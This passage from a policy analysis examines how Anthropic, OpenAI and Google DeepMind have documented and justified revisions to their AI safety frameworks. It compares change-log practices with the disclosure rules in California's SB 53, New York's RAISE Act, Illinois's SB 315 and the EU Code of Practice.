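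A commenter on his post defended one part of the change. The old rule seemed to require Anthropic to finish each round within three months of finishing the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take. A rule about when to start testing avoids this problem. The commenter's argument for rewriting the rule is better than the one in the log, but it doesn't explain why the interval had to double.

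Anthropic's own estimate that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year suggests what the longer interval might cost. At that pace:

- Effective compute would grow about 2.4-fold in three months.
- It would grow about 5.9-fold in six months.
- Without gains made after the main training run, it would grow about 3.4-fold in six months, so the fourfold rule would not have triggered a test by then.

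The first policy also required a sixfold buffer, a safety margin between the models Anthropic tested and models that might cross a threshold. The buffer would have comfortably covered growth over three months but only just covered growth over six. Anthropic dropped it in the same update, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

These averages show that the two changes reinforced each other. Anthropic listed the changes under separate headings and didn't discuss their combined effect. Real models improve in jumps, so the averages don't show that Anthropic would have missed a dangerous model.

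### Distillation attacks and safety drills

In version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped promising to protect models under its ASL-2 safeguards from distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. It argued that these models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. The change is clear, and the reason is relevant because a copy of a harmless model would also be harmless.

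But the same argument would apply to every other ASL-2 protection against theft, because those protections cover the same models. Anthropic didn't explain why distillation was different. It might have thought the attack was unusually expensive to stop, or that it had little chance of stopping it. The company also dropped its commitment to protect against "scaled attacks" without defining the term in the log or giving a separate reason. It could at least have supported its claim about what the models could do by linking to its already-published overviews of the Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet evaluations.

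OpenAI gives even less support for its logged decision to "deprioritize safety drills". The company said it was shifting its attention to "a more durable approach" of continuously attacking its own safeguards and assessing how well they worked. It did not report the results of any drill, and "deprioritize" could mean holding fewer drills or none.

The replacement also tests something different, because attacking a safeguard shows whether it holds, whereas a drill can show whether staff know what to do when it fails. OpenAI's later 30-minute deadline for dealing with the most serious alerts gives its staff good reason to practise. OpenAI may have found its earlier drills unhelpful, but readers would have learned much more from a sentence about what happened in them than from the word "durable".

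### Changes missing from the logs

Outsiders found several changes that the companies didn't record. The table checks their findings against the old and new texts and the logs.

| Unlogged change | Found by | Do the texts confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: no general promise to test fine-tuned versions | Steven Adler | Mostly |
| OpenAI, 2025: no general promise of independent audits | ailabwatch | Yes |
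| OpenAI, 2025: less emphasis on forecasting | ailabwatch | Partly |
| OpenAI, 2025: no provision for "unknown unknowns" | ailabwatch | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2024: a wider exception for careless competitors | Stein-Perlman | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2024: possibly less coverage of moderately skilled attackers | Stein-Perlman | Probably |
| Google DeepMind, 2026: commitments made in the name of "Google" | GovAI reviewer | Yes |

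Other changes missing from the logs include OpenAI's looser wording on Critical cyberattacks and Google DeepMind's removal of a stealth threshold.

Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, Goldman and Kahn reported. He was still happy overall to see the update, which he thought had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required.

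In its 2023 framework, OpenAI had promised to test both base models and versions fine-tuned "for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. For instance, an evaluator might train a model further on biology to see how much more it could help someone make a weapon. Testing fine-tuned versions matters because an attacker who can fine-tune a model may get abilities from it that never appear in ordinary use.

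OpenAI's 2025 version requires tests on a model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, but the rest of the method depends on how much access people will have. It gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. Letting users fine-tune an existing model can also bring it back under the framework if the change makes earlier reports out of date. But a fine-tuned version of a model below High generally doesn't need additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant increase in capability.

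Adler was therefore right that OpenAI had dropped the general promise, although some requirements remain. OpenAI doesn't mention the change in its log. In the closest item, the company says it now provides "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities, with no hint that it had narrowed a commitment.

Goldman and Kahn's article doesn't include a reply from OpenAI to Adler. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson on a different matter, a report that the company had cut the time it spent on safety testing. The spokesperson pointed to the new framework and said the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous". Even if that is true, it doesn't address whether OpenAI should have logged the change.

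Stein-Perlman, writing as ailabwatch, found the same sentence about fine-tuning and claimed that OpenAI had never followed it. He made a similar claim about independent audits. OpenAI promised in its 2023 framework that qualified third parties would audit its evaluation results, but it now commits to outside evaluation only if it thinks a release warrants it and finds it feasible. He called the new wording weaker but more honest. He also thought OpenAI had ignored its provision for "unknown unknowns", and was glad the company removed it because it had never made sense to him.

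If he is right, OpenAI used the revision partly to make its promises match what it was already doing. That can be sensible, since a rule nobody follows misleads the public. But to write an honest log entry, OpenAI would have had to admit that it hadn't kept the old promise. Anthropic made some similar admissions on its web page in 2024, which shows that a developer can do so without much harm to itself.

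Stein-Perlman's point about forecasting is less clear-cut. OpenAI described its 2023 framework as a way to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks, and forecasting is much less prominent in the new version. But OpenAI still promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and to consider its forecasts when deciding whether to test a model during development.

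### Anthropic's unlogged exception

One of the changes missing from Anthropic's notes on version 2.0 later became central to its policy. Version 1.0 let Anthropic substantially loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and required it to consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. Stein-Perlman quotes this passage and its replacement, which applies when a competitor is about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that poses a serious risk to the world. The new passage no longer requires Anthropic to consult governments before it lowers its own safeguards, though the company would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

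The new passage was in a footnote, and no heading in the log covers it. Anthropic never claimed the list was complete, but two new types of internal report get their own heading, and an exception that could suspend the policy's main promise is surely more notable. Stein-Perlman thought the idea behind the exception was fine, but he wanted Anthropic to acknowledge the danger more frankly, for example by saying how many people it expected its actions to kill each year.

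The log also has no entry for the rewritten weapons threshold, which Stein-Perlman thought might leave out moderately sophisticated non-state attackers. The concern is reasonable because the first version didn't specify a skill level, though Anthropic might argue that a model able to help these attackers would usually help beginners too.

He also found that a promise had disappeared. Anthropic had planned to publish a list of security measures after RAND released a report on the subject, but he noted that no list had followed the report's release in May 2024. Anthropic published a long description of its planned ASL-3 controls with version 2.0, though it called the plans non-binding. Readers could regard the description as a late substitute for the list, but Anthropic didn't explain in the log whether it intended one.

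Outside comparisons can also be wrong. Stein-Perlman accused Anthropic of misdescribing its original autonomy threshold as a "yellow line", the company's term for a test score that serves as an early warning. An Anthropic employee disputed this, and another commenter checked the original documents and concluded that the company was basically right, though the wording was confusing. Stein-Perlman withdrew the criticism and corrected it elsewhere. If the policy had defined the threshold clearly, neither side would have had to work out what it had meant a year earlier.

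### Why keep the notes short?

Developers have good reason to keep some details secret. If a developer explained exactly which skill most groups lack to make a biological weapon, it could help a group decide whom to recruit. But only four of the twenty changes specifically altered a weapons threshold or category. OpenAI gave one of its fullest explanations for one of those four, which concerned nuclear weapons, even though much of that subject is classified.

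Anthropic may redact material from its Risk Reports to protect public safety, privacy or intellectual property, or to meet legal obligations, but it must disclose that a redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. The company could apply the same rule to its change log. For example, it could disclose that a confidential study supported a new threshold and that an outside reviewer had read the study. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, but they would know that the study existed.

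Legal exposure probably matters too, though it is harder to document. If a company gives a specific reason for relaxing a precaution and its internal records contradict that reason, the statement could be used against the company later. Its lawyers therefore have an incentive to prefer "clarified" to a statement of fact. The incentive is strongest when the real reason is cost or a missed deadline, and those are the reasons outsiders most need to know.

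Few people would read a log that explained every edit in full, and OpenAI's twelve items already take up more than a page. To keep the log readable, a company can limit an entry to two sentences and link to the evidence, as Anthropic did with its reasons for version 3.0. The same approach would work for smaller changes.

Some revisions also rest on judgement because no good evidence exists yet. Admitting this in a sentence, as Google DeepMind does for manipulation, stops readers from assuming that the developer is withholding a study.

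### Cheaper ways to explain a change

Adding a citation would often take almost no effort. Google DeepMind says its annual reviews draw, as necessary, on research, evaluation results and its record of following the framework, so it may already have much of the material it would need to cite. But the cited work has to be public. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained to Goldman and Kahn that developers were launching models well before publishing the safety documents they had promised, or without publishing them at all.

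A redline would have shown the edits on fine-tuning and careless competitors without anyone having to decide whether they were notable. For a complete rewrite, a developer could instead list each old commitment and mark it as kept, changed or dropped. The list would take longer to prepare than a redline but would help readers more, because they would not have to search the new text for missing commitments.

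Developers could also say what would make them reverse a decision. When Anthropic extended its testing interval, for instance, it could have promised to return to three months if a six-monthly round found that a model had already crossed a threshold. It came closest to this when it wrote on its web page, about the buffer it had dropped, that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future, but it didn't say what would make them necessary.

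The most specific conditions in the frameworks tend to permit weaker precautions. Google DeepMind says it may adjust its recommended security if, for example, similarly capable public models have weaker protection, or if the benefits of openly releasing a model outweigh the risks. It gives no comparable examples of what would make it recommend stronger security.

Even a loose statement about future revisions gives outsiders something to check. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical. The 2025 version was still in force when OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported a month earlier that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI broke no rule, because it had never committed to the update, but readers could compare its stated expectation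 with the events and see that the revision was late.

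## What does the law require a developer to say when it changes a framework?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their safety frameworks. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027 and Illinois from 1 January 2028. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must record how and why they changed their frameworks and give that record to a regulator, but they do not necessarily have to publish it. None of these rules requires a company to publish evidence for a change. Companies can also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their better-known frameworks, so the legally required justification may be missing from the change log that most people read.

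### California's 30-day rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the criteria that trigger updates to the framework.

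Under SB 53, a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the revised text along with "a justification" for the change. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted, the statute leaves the key term undefined. It uses the phrase elsewhere only for changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, that count towards the total computation used to train it. The law also does not specify what a justification must contain.

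The definition of a framework suggests a workable reading. SB 53 defines it as a company's documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, so a change is presumably material if it could significantly affect how the company does any of those things. A catastrophic risk, in turn, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

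- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

On this reading, a company might not have to justify removing persuasion from its framework, as OpenAI did in 2025, before the law took effect. A model that helped a propagandist swing an election would not fit any of the three descriptions, although one that defrauded people on its own initiative could. But a company that removed nuclear weapons from its framework would probably have to justify the change, because the legislature listed those weapons in the definition. Anthropic removed its nuclear and radiological thresholds in February 2026, after the law took effect.

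The 30-day period also allows a company to explain a change after acting on it. A company could relax a safeguard, release a model eight days later and publish its justification three weeks after that. It would have to publish a transparency report with the model, summarising the risk assessments done under its framework, but the law doesn't require that report to mention the framework change. Anthropic's own rule is stricter on timing because it requires publication by the day a new version takes effect.

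### A reason without evidence

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore justify a change without citing a study or a test result.

An explanation with very little detail might satisfy the law. Anthropic's log entry on its revised threshold for novel weapons gives only an aim. California's Attorney General could argue that such an entry isn't a justification, and Anthropic could answer that the law doesn't require more detail.

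A company that rewrites its whole framework has even more freedom. SB 53 doesn't clearly require a separate reason for each change, so the company could treat the rewrite as one modification and give one general justification. Anthropic's general reasons for version 3.0 of its policy, for example, don't explain why the company removed its nuclear threshold. A separate reason for each change would be much more useful to readers.

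The law does require the stated reason to be honest. A company must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that says it relaxed a safeguard because tests showed the safeguard was unnecessary wouldn't have to publish the tests, but it could be violating the law if they showed the opposite.

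Employees may be the people most likely to notice a misleading justification, because someone on a preparedness team could recognise one that would look reasonable to an outsider. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report their employer to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe it has violated the law.

A company may redact a document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But it must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

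Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. Penalties apply to missing documents, misleading statements and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, so the threat of an embarrassing lawsuit may do more than the fine to encourage compliance.

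### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has revision rules nearly identical to California's, including the yearly review, the 30-day deadline and the undefined term "material modification". Unlike California's law, it requires companies to describe their approach "in detail", but this requirement applies to the framework and not explicitly to the justification for changing it.

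A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will implement the RAISE Act. The act has a section on rulemaking authority, so New York may be able to clarify what counts as a material change without passing another law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original limits were ten times higher.

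Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the same duty to publish a justification within 30 days. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states as well as elsewhere.

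Illinois requires an independent audit every year, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of the published documents and to any other material reasonably necessary for the audit.

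The audit covers compliance with the entire section on frameworks. An auditor should therefore check whether the company published a justification for each material change and met the deadline. The law doesn't directly require the auditor to decide whether the change was wise or well supported. But the same section bans misleading statements, so an auditor could compare a company's stated reason with its internal records, which is the closest any of the three states comes to checking the evidence.

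The audit report must describe material deviations from the requirements and explain the reasons for them. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Illinois won't require the audits until 2028, so they can't resolve doubts about the 2026 revisions soon.

### The EU's change log

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and they can choose other ways to meet their obligations (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code's safety and security chapter is for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life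 Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The Code has a much clearer rule for change logs than any of the state laws. For "any update" to its framework, material or not, a company must include a log describing "how and why" it changed the framework, with a version number and the date. The rule would cover edits like OpenAI's unlogged change from "all" software projects to "many" critical systems, even if OpenAI considered it minor.

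The Code is also more specific about when a company must reconsider its framework. It must do so every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or its own compliance. The Code gives three examples of such grounds:

- The company will develop models in a materially different way that could foreseeably make the risk from one of them unacceptable.
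- Serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risk from one of its models is unacceptable.
- The risk from one of its models has changed materially, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective or the model has developed new capabilities.

Both a company's own incidents and those involving "similar models" count. The break-in at Hugging Face could therefore have given OpenAI's competitors grounds to reassess their frameworks, if it suggested that their own models posed an unacceptable risk. A company that reassessed its framework and found it adequate could leave the text unchanged, and the public might never know about the reassessment.

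The reassessment must cover how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. The company must also identify any failures to follow its framework since the last assessment and the reasons for them. If the failures could continue, it must plan how to prevent them. Anthropic published a similar account of its own lapses in 2024, but the Code doesn't explicitly require companies to publish theirs.

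The change log has the same problem, because the regulator would see all of it but readers might see a shortened version or none. A company must give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, unredacted access to an update within five business days of approving it. The company has to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

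Companies must also be able to give the AI Office detailed descriptions of their model evaluations, including the results, and records of key decisions about risk. The framework must justify the company's risk tiers, which serve much the same purpose as capability thresholds. A company that moved a tier would have to justify its new position as well as explain the move, although the log entry still needs to give only a reason.

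The Code also restricts some changes to threat models. Companies that follow it must always assess specified risks, including harmful manipulation, even if they leave persuasion out of their best-known framework. The Code defines some attackers too. For example, its "non-state external threats" are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A company can define its own attackers differently, but this doesn't change the Code's definition.

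The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to request information, access models and recall them, took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 101 of the AI Act also lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Code is voluntary, these penalties are for violating the Act. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with it.

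| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Material | Material | Material | All |
| Explanation required | "A justification" | "A justification" | "A justification" | How and why |
| Deadline | Publish within 30 days | Publish within 30 days | Publish within 30 days | AI Office access within five business days of approval |
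| Guaranteed to be public? | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | No |
| Evidence required with the explanation? | No | No | No, but a yearly audit | No, but the AI Office can request evaluation results |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

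### Combining the rules in one framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might combine the Californian and European rules. It compares versions from August and November 2025 and marks which passages in the later one come from the Code, the AI Act or SB 53. The November version added a "Changelog" section. The Code already required a log when METR wrote the August version, so the new section both corrected an omission and prepared for California's law.

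METR's example is a useful guide but not a substitute for the legal texts. The hypothetical company commits in its overview to publishing summaries of its framework. That may be enough under the Code, but California requires developers to publish the framework itself, with only the necessary redactions. METR warns that the example may not comply fully with the rules and doesn't recommend it as a safety policy for companies that have no legal need for it.

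A single log could satisfy both sets of rules if the company published it within 30 days, gave the AI Office access within five business days and explained every change. Such a log would be better than any of the three companies' existing ones, but neither set of rules would require it to cite evidence.

### Two frameworks, two explanations

Companies can instead put their voluntary commitments and legal obligations in separate documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance frameworks. The company could therefore publish the justification that California requires in a compliance framework and say less, or nothing, in the policy's log. The lack of a reason for a change in that log doesn't prove that Anthropic has broken the law.

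OpenAI's equivalent is its Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI promises a change log like the one the Code requires, on California's deadline. The log covers only material updates, though, while the Code requires an entry for every update. OpenAI could satisfy the Code by giving the remaining entries to the AI Office, but the public would not see them.

Companies have a good reason to keep their voluntary promises separate from the framework the law requires. Under SB 53, a company can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. If Anthropic's 2023 policy had been a framework under that law, the company's late round of tests could have been a violation. A company may make more ambitious voluntary promises if missing one won't lead to a fine. But the document it is legally bound to follow may then be the less ambitious one.

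This separation might not hold up in court. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, and Anthropic's voluntary policy fits the description of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could argue that the legal duties apply to the policy whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic could reply that the law refers to "a" framework and that it chose its compliance framework to be that one. Even if Anthropic were right, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to what it wrote in the voluntary policy and its log.

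The next table lists four revisions made while SB 53 was in force and shows whether each would probably have needed a justification if it had appeared in the company's legal framework.

| Revision in 2026 | Probably material under SB 53? | Explanation in the framework's own log |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.0 removed nuclear and radiological thresholds | Yes, the law names both kinds of weapon | None, only a link to a post about the rewrite |
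| Google DeepMind 3.1 removed a threshold for models too stealthy to monitor | Yes, the law covers models that evade control | None |
| Anthropic 3.3 redefined its threshold for novel weapons | Yes, it changed which models need stronger safeguards | An aim, but no reason |
| Anthropic 3.4 excluded constant progress from its research threshold | Unclear, since fast progress isn't itself a catastrophic risk under the law | A detailed argument |

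The best-explained change in these logs is the one that the law least clearly requires a developer to explain. It is unclear whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind gave fuller reasons for the other three changes in a separate legal document. Readers could check this much more easily if the companies linked each log entry to its legal justification, or stated that they had judged the change immaterial.
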